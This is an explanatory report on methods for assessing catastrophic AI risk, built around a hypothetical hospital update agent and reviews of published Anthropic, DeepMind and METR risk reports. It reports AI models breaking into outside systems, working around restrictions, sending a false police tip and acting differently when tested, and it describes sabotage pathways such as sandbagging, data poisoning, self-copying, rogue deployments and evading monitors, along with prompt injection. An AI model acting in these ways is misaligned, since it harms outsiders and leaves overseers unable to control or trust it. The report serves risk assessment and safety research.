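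Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum used trees in 2017 to analyse a takeover by a superintelligent AI, but some other authors doubt that trees suit advanced AI. Koessler and Schuett say that trees may be too simple when used alone, because they reduce causes to yes-or-no events in straight chains. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues decided against trees for a study of AI agents inside an AI company (*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, 2026). In their view, trees trace accidents to the failure of individual parts and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

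Assessors can put any event they think of into a fault tree, so the complaint about failed parts is only partly right. Event 6 in the pump tree, for example, is not a failure, since the company designed the agent to install updates quickly. Feedback is a more serious problem, because a standard fault tree has no gate for a cause that strengthens itself. For instance, each uneventful month might make hospital staff trust the checker a little more, so they review fewer updates themselves and find fewer problems that might have shaken their trust. A finished tree also looks complete, and people tend to overlook missing branches.

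### Unsafe commands instead of broken parts

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a four-step method for finding how accidents can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. It grew out of engineer Nancy Leveson's theory that accidents in complex systems come mostly from unsafe interactions and inadequate control.

First, analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a dangerous state of the whole system, such as "pumps at many hospitals are running faulty software". Wisakanto and colleagues use the word for a source of harm, such as a capability or an access right, so anyone who combines the two methods must distinguish these meanings.

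In the second step, analysts draw a diagram showing which people and systems can give commands to which others, and what information comes back. For the update agent, an engineer at the vendor can pause a rollout, the checker can approve or reject updates, and the agent can install them on hospital computers. Installation reports go back to the engineer.

Analysts then go through every command and look for circumstances in which it would be unsafe. STPA supplies four possibilities. Take the engineer's power to pause a rollout:

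- The engineer does not give the command when it is needed, and the rollout continues after the first pumps stop.
- The engineer gives it when it does harm, by pausing an urgent repair for a flaw that criminals are already using.
- The engineer gives it at the wrong time, after the agent has reached every hospital.
- The command lasts for the wrong length of time, because the engineer lifts the pause before anyone has found the fault.

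According to *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which applies STPA to AI, a full description of an unsafe control action includes the controller, the command, how the command is unsafe, the context and the resulting hazard. Analysts using this format have to be more specific than "the engineer reacts badly."

The last step is to explain how each unsafe action could happen. For example, the pause could come too late for several reasons. The engineer may have accurate information but need a manager's signature. The reports may show every installation as a success because the pumps run normally for three days. The command may wait in a queue behind thousands of installations. Or the agent may stop at once, but the pumps it has already updated keep the fault. No component breaks in any of these cases, so an analyst who looked only for broken parts could miss them all.

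Carlucci and colleagues applied the method to a generic AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. They drew a diagram with three controllers (a safety team, an engineer and the agent), listed six losses and eight hazards, and examined seven commands. One hazard is that the safeguards no longer match what the model can do. One unsafe action is a shutdown order that arrives after the agent has produced harmful output. The causes they list include slow approval procedures, delayed information, trust built on good past performance, and each person's assumption that someone else is watching.

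Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods. In the first, they read AI companies' published safety documents as if they described a single control system. The documents named an officer who could widen the internal use of a model before a full audit, but nobody with the matching power to narrow it. In the second, they looked for danger in the ordinary variation of people's work. This analysis suggested that safeguards can weaken together, because staff relax each of them under the same pressures, such as the wish to work faster and fatigue from too many alerts. The pump tree could not represent this sort of gradual change. However, they worked from public documents and did not confirm that any of this happens in practice. They also stress that other analysts might have drawn a different diagram and found different hazards.

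*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts for the last step that connect each part of a control loop to features of AI that could make it fail. However, it concentrates on a simple loop and does not yet fully address systems with several AI agents or no single controller. Both conditions held on the cold evening when several vendors' restarts overloaded the grid. Analysts who applied STPA to one vendor would find a sound loop. They would need a wider diagram that includes the grid operator, and they might then notice that nobody tells the operator when the restarts will happen.

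Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, also found that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. The paper cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that would probably have led to at least four fewer major incidents if they had been discovered earlier. The Google result is the stronger evidence because it concerns real incidents, but it comes from keeping online services running, not from advanced AI. The AI studies show that STPA produces plausible causes, but not how many of those causes a good workshop would have found anyway.

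### Describing scenarios by seven dimensions

Once assessors have a few scenarios, they can make more by changing one feature at a time. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes risks along seven dimensions, which can serve as these features.

| Dimension | Possible values | Pump scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional or unintentional | Unintentional |
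| Competency | The AI's capability or its failure | Failure |
| Entity | Humans, AI or both | Both |
| Polarity | One agent or several that interact | One |
| Linearity | A straight causal chain, or feedback and cascades | Straight chain |
| Reach | Only those involved in the activity, or third parties too | Third parties, since patients did not choose the agent |
| Order | A first effect or a knock-on effect | First effect |

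Changing the intent gives a scenario in which someone plants the fault in the pump update. Changing the order gives one that is easier to overlook, in which hospitals frightened by the pump accident switch off automatic updates and criminals exploit the unpatched flaws months later. The values in the table allow 192 combinations, which is far too many to write up, and some would make little sense. But if every scenario on a list involves one agent, a straight chain and a first effect, the assessors have probably not searched widely enough.

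Chin also sketches pathways for six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Each sketch has a hazard, an event and a consequence, connected by a flowchart.

For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is AI displacing human labour, and the consequence is people losing their autonomy. Businesses adopt the systems widely because they are useful. Employers then need fewer people, and those who lose their jobs can no longer afford basic necessities. No single system or decision causes the outcome. Chin classes the risk as unintentional, multi-agent and non-linear, which makes it a systemic pathway. Chin argues that barriers are hard to place at the start of the chain because most people want capable AI, so much of the work has to come later, by managing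 how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met.

The link between lost wages and lost autonomy is the weakest. Governments could tax an economy run by machines and support people who have no work, and a complete scenario would have to explain why they do not. Some of the labels are also debatable. Chin describes the reach of this risk as limited to those involved in the activity, but people who have nothing to do with AI can lose their jobs to it. Chin also labels competency "variable" in the discussion of the risk but "competent" in the summary table. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective. The dimensions are more useful for generating new scenarios than for classifying them.

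### How many scenarios, and who should write them

Assessors rarely have time to both cover many threats and analyse each in depth. Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Touzet and colleagues observe that publicly available scenarios instead tend to focus on one domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually leave out part of the chain from hazard to harm.

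Very long lists are also hard to use. Carlucci and colleagues produced about 250 scenarios for their simple diagram, found them far too detailed to work with, and grouped them into about 30 general types. But some dangers are visible only in detail. In the pump tree, the shared mistake about standby appeared only after the broad event "the trial does not expose the fault" was split into its causes. A sensible compromise is to write a short paragraph for every candidate scenario, then draw trees for the few that could exceed the loss threshold and have the weakest barriers.

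AI companies seem to rely mostly on people's judgement to identify hazards. According to Mylius, their safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but describe no systematic method for identifying hazards. A workshop can draw on undocumented knowledge, such as what a nurse knows about how wards really share their spare pumps, but its results depend heavily on who attends. Koessler and Schuett make this point about a common workshop technique in which participants combine a few major trends into possible futures, and they add that there is little evidence that these futures come true.

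Checklists and taxonomies remind people of dangers they would otherwise forget. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend taxonomies but caution that these can give a misleading sense of completeness. Databases of past AI incidents can also mislead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that many of them depend on voluntary reports and may contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most likely or most severe ones.

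Guideword methods combine some of the strengths of both. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a group applies words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process. "More restarts than planned" leads towards the cold evening, and "no report from the hospital" leads to an engineer who does not know that pumps have stopped. Carlucci and colleagues set HAZOP aside because it assumes a process with well-defined stages and a clear purpose. That is a good reason not to use it for a general-purpose chatbot, but installing an update has clear stages. For the update agent, the company could ask participants to write down their own scenarios first, then run a guideword session, and introduce a taxonomy only at the end, so that its categories do not steer their thinking from the start.

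AI can also do some of this work. Carlucci and colleagues used one language model to draft their 250 scenarios and another to sort them into groups. They checked the drafts, but they warn that using AI this way can skew which scenarios people consider. They did not compare the drafts with a list that experts had written unaided, so their study does not show whether the model found more than people would have.

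*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which a language model carries out STPA. For every command in the diagram, the tool creates a slot for each of the four ways the command could be unsafe, and the model has to fill each slot or justify leaving it empty. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Machines suit this job because it is tedious and easy for people to abandon halfway.

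However, the slots cover only what is in the diagram, which the model draws freely. If it leaves out the hospital technicians, the tool will create no slots for their commands. Tetteh and colleagues list other typical faults of AI-drafted analyses, such as citations of nonexistent safety standards and requirements too vague to test. The choice of model also matters. When they had models analyse the tool itself, a keyword count found 26 of the tool's 29 safety principles in the work of two frontier models, but only 15 in the work of a weaker pair.

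The update agent and its checker run on the same model. If the agent's maker also uses that model to write the scenarios, they may leave out the same things the agent and checker miss. The company would do better to use a different model for the tedious work of listing scenarios, and to have people draw the diagram and judge the results.

### A record for each scenario

Assessors need to record each scenario, however they found it, in a form that others can check. A practical record has six fields: the first event, the steps, the barriers, the harm, the assumptions and the evidence. The first four follow Touzet and colleagues' description of a well-formed scenario. Wisakanto and colleagues call for the other two, and also ask assessors to note how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that the full register state its scope, the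 methods used to produce its entries, and what has changed between versions.

The evidence field should include what nobody has checked yet, because those gaps tell the company what to test next. The comparison with installation by hand, which the scope statement requires, can go under the assumptions. This is the record for the generator scenario:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| First event | On a winter night, the agent starts to update the controllers of backup generators at 12 hospitals in one region. Each generator is out of service for an hour. |
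| Steps | The agent restarts control equipment at the power company that supplies all 12 hospitals. The equipment fails to come back, and the region loses power. The generators cannot start. Batteries in ventilators and other devices run down before the power returns. |
| Barriers | The checker examines each job separately and does not compare schedules. Hospital staff could postpone the generator update but do not know about the restart. Batteries give staff some time. Staff may be able to start a generator by hand, if someone who knows how is on duty. |
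| Harm | More than 50 patients die or suffer serious injury. |
| Assumptions | All 12 hospitals allow maintenance on the same night. A generator cannot run while its controller is updating; if it can, the scenario fails. If staff did the work by hand, each organisation would choose its own date, so an overlap at all 12 would be less likely. |
| Evidence | The agent's current settings permit both jobs on the same night. Nobody has tested whether the agent would schedule them together, or asked the hospitals how long their batteries last. |

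## Direct pathways: harm from the system's own actions

A scenario record, such as the one for the hospital generators, describes how a harm would unfold, but assessors must still determine whether the system could cause it. A direct pathway requires four conditions to hold together. The system must be capable of the harmful actions. Something must start the sequence, either a tendency to act in ways its operators would not accept or an error. The deployment must give the system the affordances it needs. Finally, the barriers must fail.

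Each condition needs its own evidence. Capability tests show what the system can do. Alignment assessments, in which testers give a model chances to misbehave and record what it does, give evidence of its tendencies. Access settings show its affordances, and drills show whether the barriers work. If one condition clearly does not hold, assessors can rule out the scenario without settling the others. Affordances used to be the easiest condition to rule out, but that is changing. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that staff use Claude Mythos Preview so widely that it could attempt most of the actions on the company's list of dangers, and that limited access alone could not rule out any of them.

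### Misaligned actions and plain mistakes

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evaluation group METR sorts evidence by whether AI agents have the means to do harm, a motive that might lead them to try, and an opportunity to succeed despite the safeguards. This scheme suits misaligned action better than mistakes, because an agent can do harm without a motive, for example by installing the wrong software on a ventilator.

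Anthropic has drawn the line between misalignment and mistakes in different places. Its February 2026 threat model included "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations", while the April version excluded "honest mistakes" and deliberate misuse by people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the definition that the company adopted in August. Under that definition, a computation is misaligned if it could affect the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the document that sets out how Claude should behave. This doesn't require a wish to do harm, so it covers a model that ignores a restriction to finish its task, though not one that misreads a label.

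The distinction affects what counts as good evidence. Testers can estimate how often a system makes mistakes by counting them in trials. If it completes n realistic trials without a failure, they can be about 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 3/n. To show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 of the update agent's installations go badly wrong, the company would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. The trials must also resemble real use. The pump fault appears only after three days, so a million one-hour trials would not reveal it.

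Counting failures in trials is less reliable for misaligned action, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has found models doing this in some scenarios. Even a thousand trials without a failure may therefore not show how a model behaves outside testing.

Barriers also differ in whether they catch mistakes as well as deliberate harm. Many AI companies use a second model to check an agent's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Such a monitor may catch an agent that writes out a plan to evade a restriction. It is much less likely to catch the pump error, because the agent's reasoning would be mistaken but show no bad intent. A three-day trial on a real pump would expose the fault whether the agent had overlooked it or planted it.

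### Anthropic's eight pathways

Anthropic has published the most detailed assessments of direct pathways for its own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from the company's summer 2025 models to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) extended the approach to the whole company but concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. The report calls the danger sabotage, meaning that a model uses its access to an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely.

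The assessors described eight pathways and rated how often the model would have to misbehave in each and how difficult the hardest single action would be. They then rated each mitigating factor by how much it adds to their confidence that the pathway is not a major risk. "Lack of propensity" means evidence that the model is not inclined to behave this way. The last column lists only the factors rated moderate or strong.

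| Pathway | How often | How difficult | Lack of propensity | Monitoring and related safeguards | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose, a little at a time ("diffuse sandbagging") | High | Low | Strong | Weak | |
| Sabotaging a few important pieces of safety research | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate | |
| Planting hidden weaknesses in code for later models to use | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate | Standard security defences |
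| Corrupting the data that trains later models | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | |
| Copying itself to outside computers and running there | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate | High odds of detection; limited stakes |
| Running unmonitored inside the company for a long period | Moderate | High | Moderate | Weak | |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Moderate | Moderate | |
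| Distorting decisions in major governments | High | Moderate | Strong | Weak | Limited affordances |

The pathways in the top two rows both target Anthropic's safety research, but the evidence against each is different. In diffuse sandbagging, each act is easy, such as writing a bug, wasting time on an unpromising idea or giving a false answer about why a program crashed. To cause a catastrophe, the model would have to do this very often while keeping its error rate believable. Anthropic argues that only a model with a consistent harmful goal would do this across so many tasks, and it found no sign of such a goal in its tests. It therefore rates lack of propensity as strong evidence against this pathway. Monitoring is weak because a deliberate bug looks like any other bug, and a model may not need to write down any reasoning before making one.

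The targeted version needs only a few acts, such as tampering with an experiment so that its result reverses. The model would have to find an experiment that matters and change it without the researchers noticing, which Anthropic considers difficult. But a few acts don't require a consistent goal. An unusual situation might make the model depart from its normal behaviour once, at the wrong moment, so the lack of propensity gets only a moderate rating. Monitoring works better here than against sandbagging, because each act would look plainly wrong to anyone who saw it. Researchers could also undo most of the damage if they caught it reasonably quickly.

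Anthropic's ratings make sense because sandbagging can stay hidden even when it is frequent. Frequent misbehaviour would be easier to catch if monitors had a meaningful and independent chance q of catching each bad act. The chance that n acts all escape would then be (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 5%, three acts all escape with a probability of 86%, but 200 acts all escape less than once in 25,000 tries. Neither assumption holds for sandbagging. The chance of recognising one sloppy bug as deliberate may be close to zero. The chances are also not independent, since a monitor that can't tell a deliberate bug from an accidental one will fail on all 200.

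No row in the table combines low frequency with low difficulty. Anthropic says that its general findings about a model's goals and abilities carry less weight when a pathway needs few or simple actions, and that specific safeguards then matter more. In Anthropic's research department, a single easy act may rarely do great damage, because staff check important results in several ways. A single easy act could do far more damage if the agent can install software at 400 hospitals.

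The pathways also stop before anyone is hurt, so they are not complete scenarios as Touzet and colleagues define the term. Anthropic describes them as intermediate outcomes that could set up a later catastrophe, and argues that most of the catastrophic risk would have to pass through one of them or something similar. To estimate deaths, an assessor would have to add the rest of each chain of events, such as how corrupted safety research leads to the release of a dangerous model and what that model then does.

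Anthropic's report lists findings that would cast doubt on its conclusions unless the company investigated further. These include a deployment in which a pathway clearly applies but fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model is doing, a critical safety task that no human expert regularly reviews in depth, and credible evidence that a major government relies heavily on a language model for high-stakes decisions. Assessors of other systems could usefully do the same, because listing such findings makes it easier to monitor whether an assessment's assumptions still hold. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), an outside assessment of a nearly identical document, judged that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved some parts.

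### Why the rating rose to "low"

In February, Anthropic rated the overall risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". In April it rated Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", because the new model was more capable and worked with less supervision. Few outsiders could use that model, so Anthropic cut the list of pathways from eight to six, dropping other developers and governments. In June, Anthropic (2026) rated the risk from its next model "low" in a published summary, then corrected it to "very low" to match the body of the document. The August report, which again covered eight pathways, deliberately raised the rating to "low".

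The reason was a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth. In all four, the instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the test and the model was connected to the real internet. The models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, which is standard in such tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two problems in the models: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

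Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models attributes the higher rating to greater uncertainty after these disclosures. The company believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. It also applied the August report's assessments of individual pathways unchanged to the new models.

An assessor can reasonably raise the overall figure while leaving the detailed argument unchanged, because a surprise may reduce trust in the whole argument even if no single step looks wrong. Here, the incidents bear on two of the argument's main supports. They showed that Claude models would sometimes harm outsiders to complete a task, and how long such behaviour could go unnoticed. The fourth incident took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model that the February report assessed, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. The February argument relies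 on staff catching at least a few attempts at sabotage and then restricting the model, which requires someone to look in the right place. However, the incident happened in an outside partner's test, and Anthropic's monitoring mainly covers ordinary internal work. The company has since searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August builds its case on eight claims, beginning with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without detection. Its basic formula, as Mowshowitz reports it, can be written as:

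risk = probability that misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. Covert ability directly affects the last two terms, and it also affects how far tests can support a low figure for the first. The September models did better than their predecessors on one test of this ability, in which a model tries to complete a hidden side task while a second model monitors it. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22% of attempts without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it. Mythos Preview succeeded in 15% in both settings, against the weaker monitor in use at its release. Anthropic concluded that the newer model was not significantly better at undermining current oversight. Comparing each model with the monitor in use when it was released is the right way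 to judge a barrier, but on that comparison monitoring became less effective in the setting without extended reasoning, even though the monitor had been upgraded.

Outside scrutiny of the August case was light. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it made no redactions. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. Mowshowitz would lean towards "medium" and points out that nobody has strictly defined any of these words. The change from "very low" to "low" therefore indicates that the assessed risk rose, but not by how much.

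### One accepted change can be enough

Google DeepMind has tried to argue more formally that a model could not cause a catastrophe, by publishing a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one covers scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Google DeepMind argues that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it both understood its own circumstances, which is called situational awareness, and was as stealthy as the most skilled humans. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, so it should be unable to cause severe harm by scheming.

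Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They drew up their own pathways to harm and sorted them into two classes. In a precursor pathway, today's model weakens the developer's defences, and a later model exploits the weakness. The weakening may be deliberate, or it may happen because staff gradually rely too much on AI. In a harm-materialisation pathway, the model causes the severe harm itself, either through misaligned action or because people have let it operate in unsafe conditions. A precursor pathway can come before any harm-materialisation pathway and make it more likely and more severe.

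Nearly all of Anthropic's eight pathways are precursors under this division. That suits a company worried about its future models, but a hospital also needs to know what harm could happen immediately.

The reviewers then looked for cases of severe harm without exceptional stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Neither event involved concealment. Both companies had privileged access to important systems, and their ordinary controls failed. The reviewers conclude that mundane unreliability could cause severe harm without misalignment.

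CrowdStrike is a stronger example than Knight Capital, whose loss was below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, $1 billion in a single incident. Both incidents were accidents, while DeepMind's argument concerns scheming, but they still weaken that argument. The safety case assumes that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, and infers that a scheming model would need exceptional stealth to do so. If one careless update can crash millions of computers, one deliberately bad update could do the same, and investigators might well mistake it for carelessness. A model might need great stealth only if it did this repeatedly.

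Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found the test results less conclusive than the safety case needed. The results moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. The reviewers also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search, a difference that greatly affects the model's opportunities to act. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and saw only what it had published, so the company may have evidence that answers some of these objections. They were unsure whether DeepMind had used the safety case in its decision to release the model or meant it only as research.

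### Agents running without permission

METR's May 2026 report examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR staff access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them between mid-February and mid-March. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but did not have the means to make it robust enough to survive serious efforts to find it and shut it down.

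That finding supports part of Anthropic's February assessment, which treats a long-running rogue deployment as dangerous mainly if it can keep operating effectively. Capability was the only one of the four conditions that did not hold, and it is also the fastest to improve. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

METR looked only at agents that companies used internally, so its conclusion does not cover products such as the update agent. A summary on the data site URIBurner also lists the indirect undermining of human control as out of scope. The companies could redact their private information, and they could withdraw silently at any point before approving its release. METR says it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It kept the final say over the industry-wide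 report, which the companies had no right to approve.

### Which steps have already happened

In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Kumari, the models involved had become focused on solving a cybersecurity evaluation and tried to access information related to it. In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that during tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that one model had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website.

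These events contain the early steps of a direct scenario. The models could act on real systems and sometimes break into them. A tendency to press on towards a narrow goal started the sequence. The models had the necessary access, sometimes because people had granted it and sometimes by mistake. Barriers then failed, including timely detection, since about two months passed before anyone noticed and reported the false tip.

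The later steps did not follow. Anthropic described the impact of its October cases as minimal, and neither Kumari nor Mowshowitz describes losses from the Hugging Face breach close to a loss threshold. There is also little sign of the persistent, hidden goal that several of Anthropic's pathways depend on. When the company monitored Mythos 5.1 in internal use, it found the model working around safety controls or starting helper agents without permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single model responses). Those actions served the user's task rather than an independent aim. Monitoring can't rule out well-hidden goals, but the simplest reading of the 2026 events is that the models were trying too hard to finish the tasks they were given.

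Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's threat model concentrates on intentional harm and so misses cases like the Hugging Face incident, where most of the harm was incidental, including accidental corruption of OpenAI's training process. This criticism is only partly fair, because Anthropic's April threat model explicitly includes harm that occurs as a side effect of a misaligned action. But most of its eight pathways describe something close to a deliberate plot, and none describes a model that breaks into an outside company's computers to pass a test. None of the incidents was a catastrophe, so they don't show that a list of catastrophic pathways is wrong. They do show that assessors should expect to see models cause harm incidentally before they see deliberate plots, and that the outcome depends heavily on what the model can access.

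### The update agent's direct scenarios

Assessors can combine Anthropic's two ratings with the four conditions for the update agent. The table covers the scenarios already described and adds two. In one of the new scenarios, 30 hospitals freeze all updates to their intensive care equipment during a flu epidemic. The agent treats the freeze as an obstacle and installs its overdue updates anyway, which restarts the equipment while every bed is full.

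| Scenario | What starts it | Bad actions needed | Difficulty | Most useful barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden pump fault | Mistake: the trial is too short | One rollout | Low | Staged rollout |
| Unrequested repair silences an alarm | Tendency to exceed the task, plus a mistake | One repair | Moderate | Right to install only manufacturers' updates |
| Updates during a freeze | Tendency to work around restrictions | One decision, applied at 30 hospitals | Low | Freeze enforced by the hospitals' own computers |
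| Generators off during a grid restart | Mistake: separate plans for each customer | Two jobs on one night | Low | Shared maintenance calendar |
| Weakened checker | Mistake or deliberate poor work | One small change | Low | Independent review of changes to the checker |

Most of these scenarios fall in the empty corner of Anthropic's table, where a few easy actions are enough to cause harm. Evidence that the model cannot carry out long, complicated plans therefore provides little reassurance. Evidence that it has no consistent harmful goal helps more, because it makes deliberate sabotage unlikely, but all five scenarios can happen without such a goal. The company therefore has to rely mainly on barriers and on limiting what the agent can do.

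The freeze scenario shows how to check the conditions one at a time. The agent can clearly install an update. Other companies' models have shown the tendency, so the assessors should assume this agent may have it until tests suggest otherwise. They could place dummy freezes on a set of practice hospitals and count how often the agent ignores them. After 300 trials without a violation, they could be fairly confident the rate was below 1 in 100, provided the agent could not tell the practice hospitals from real ones. A rate just under 1 in 100 would still be too high for an agent that encounters dozens of freezes a year.

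Affordances are easier to assess. An engineer can find out in an afternoon whether any account the agent uses can override a freeze. If one can, the company can remove that permission, and preventing the scenario no longer depends on how the agent behaves. The checker would be a poor substitute for removing the permission, because it tests whether an update is sound and has no information about which hospitals have asked for a pause.

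Limiting the agent to a few hospitals a night would do the most good overall. It would contain the pump fault, keep the silenced alarm below the loss threshold in most versions, and stop the agent from breaking 30 freezes at once. It would help less with the generators, since even a few hospitals without power could lose more than 50 patients. The limit would also delay repairs that every hospital needs immediately because criminals are already exploiting a flaw. For those cases, the company could allow a faster rollout after an engineer and a hospital representative have both approved it, using a control that the agent cannot operate.

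## Facilitated pathways: harm a hostile person causes with or through the system

When the update agent makes a mistake, it is largely chance which hospitals suffer and which barriers the faulty update meets, whereas a hostile person chooses the target and the moment and looks for the weakest barrier. Failure rates from ordinary use are therefore a poor guide to facilitated pathways. Assessors need to ask who might want to cause the harm, what stops them now, and how much of that obstacle the system would remove.

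### Asking for help and taking control

In misuse, a user seeks a system's help with a harmful aim, for example by asking a chatbot for advice on a weapon. In a takeover, an outsider gains control of a system that someone else has deployed, as the criminals did when they stole an administrator's login for the update agent. Attackers can also plant instructions in a document that an agent reads, so that the agent treats them as orders. They can corrupt the data that a system learns from or relies on, or steal the model's weights and run a copy elsewhere, without the developer's monitoring.

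The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in 2025 that attackers could already use planted instructions, software flaws and attacks through suppliers to get through an AI system into the wider systems it connects to, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. Preventing this requires different barriers from preventing a hostile person from using the AI system as a tool.

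| | Misuse by a user | Takeover of a deployment |
|---|---|---|
| What the person gains | Knowledge, or work done on request | The deployment's access rights |
| Main barriers | Training the model to refuse, filters on requests and answers, checks on users | Secure logins, narrow access rights, approval by a second person |
| Useful evidence | Tests of what the model can do and what it refuses; trials with and without it | Access settings; attempts by hired testers to take control |

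Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to stop someone who has taken over the update agent, because "install this file at these hospitals" is a normal request for that agent. If an attacker only wants written advice, narrowing the model's access rights isn't much help either. Theft of the weights combines both cases, because the thief first breaks through the developer's security and then uses the model where nobody can monitor or ban them.

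### The actor, the stages and the obstacles

An assessor begins by naming an actor and that actor's resources. Anthropic's February report links individuals and small groups with limited resources to known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and better-resourced teams, some with expert backing, to new kinds. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic assumes in its August report that AI makes little difference to well-resourced groups seeking known weapons, because they could already make them. Mowshowitz rightly objects that making a task much easier still matters. A group that could succeed in five years without AI might succeed in one year with it, or have time for several attempts.

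The assessor then divides the attempt into stages and asks what limits the actor at each stage and how far the system removes that limit. The research organisation SaferAI has built a full quantitative method on this kind of analysis. Suppose a small group wants to make a weapon that could kill more than 50 people. The percentages below are invented, and each assumes that the earlier stages have succeeded.

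| Stage | No AI help | Help with the plan | Help with the practical work | Help with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form a workable plan | 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Obtain the materials | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Do the practical work | 1% | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| Avoid arrest until the end | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Whole attempt succeeds | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 25 |

Help with the plan quadruples the chance of success, but only to 1 in 500, because the group still cannot do the practical work. Even a perfect plan would raise it only to 1 in 400. Help with the practical work alone makes a much larger difference.

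Planning help that adds little today will matter far more if a later system removes the practical obstacle, because the chance of success in the table then rises to 1 in 25. The number of groups also matters, since 1,000 groups with a 1 in 500 chance each would produce two successes on average.

Mowshowitz points out that some groups may face only one or a few particular obstacles, which a single exchange with a model might remove. Anthropic considers long-running help more dangerous than a single exchange. That may be true on average, but an assessor should also examine actors who lack only one thing they need.

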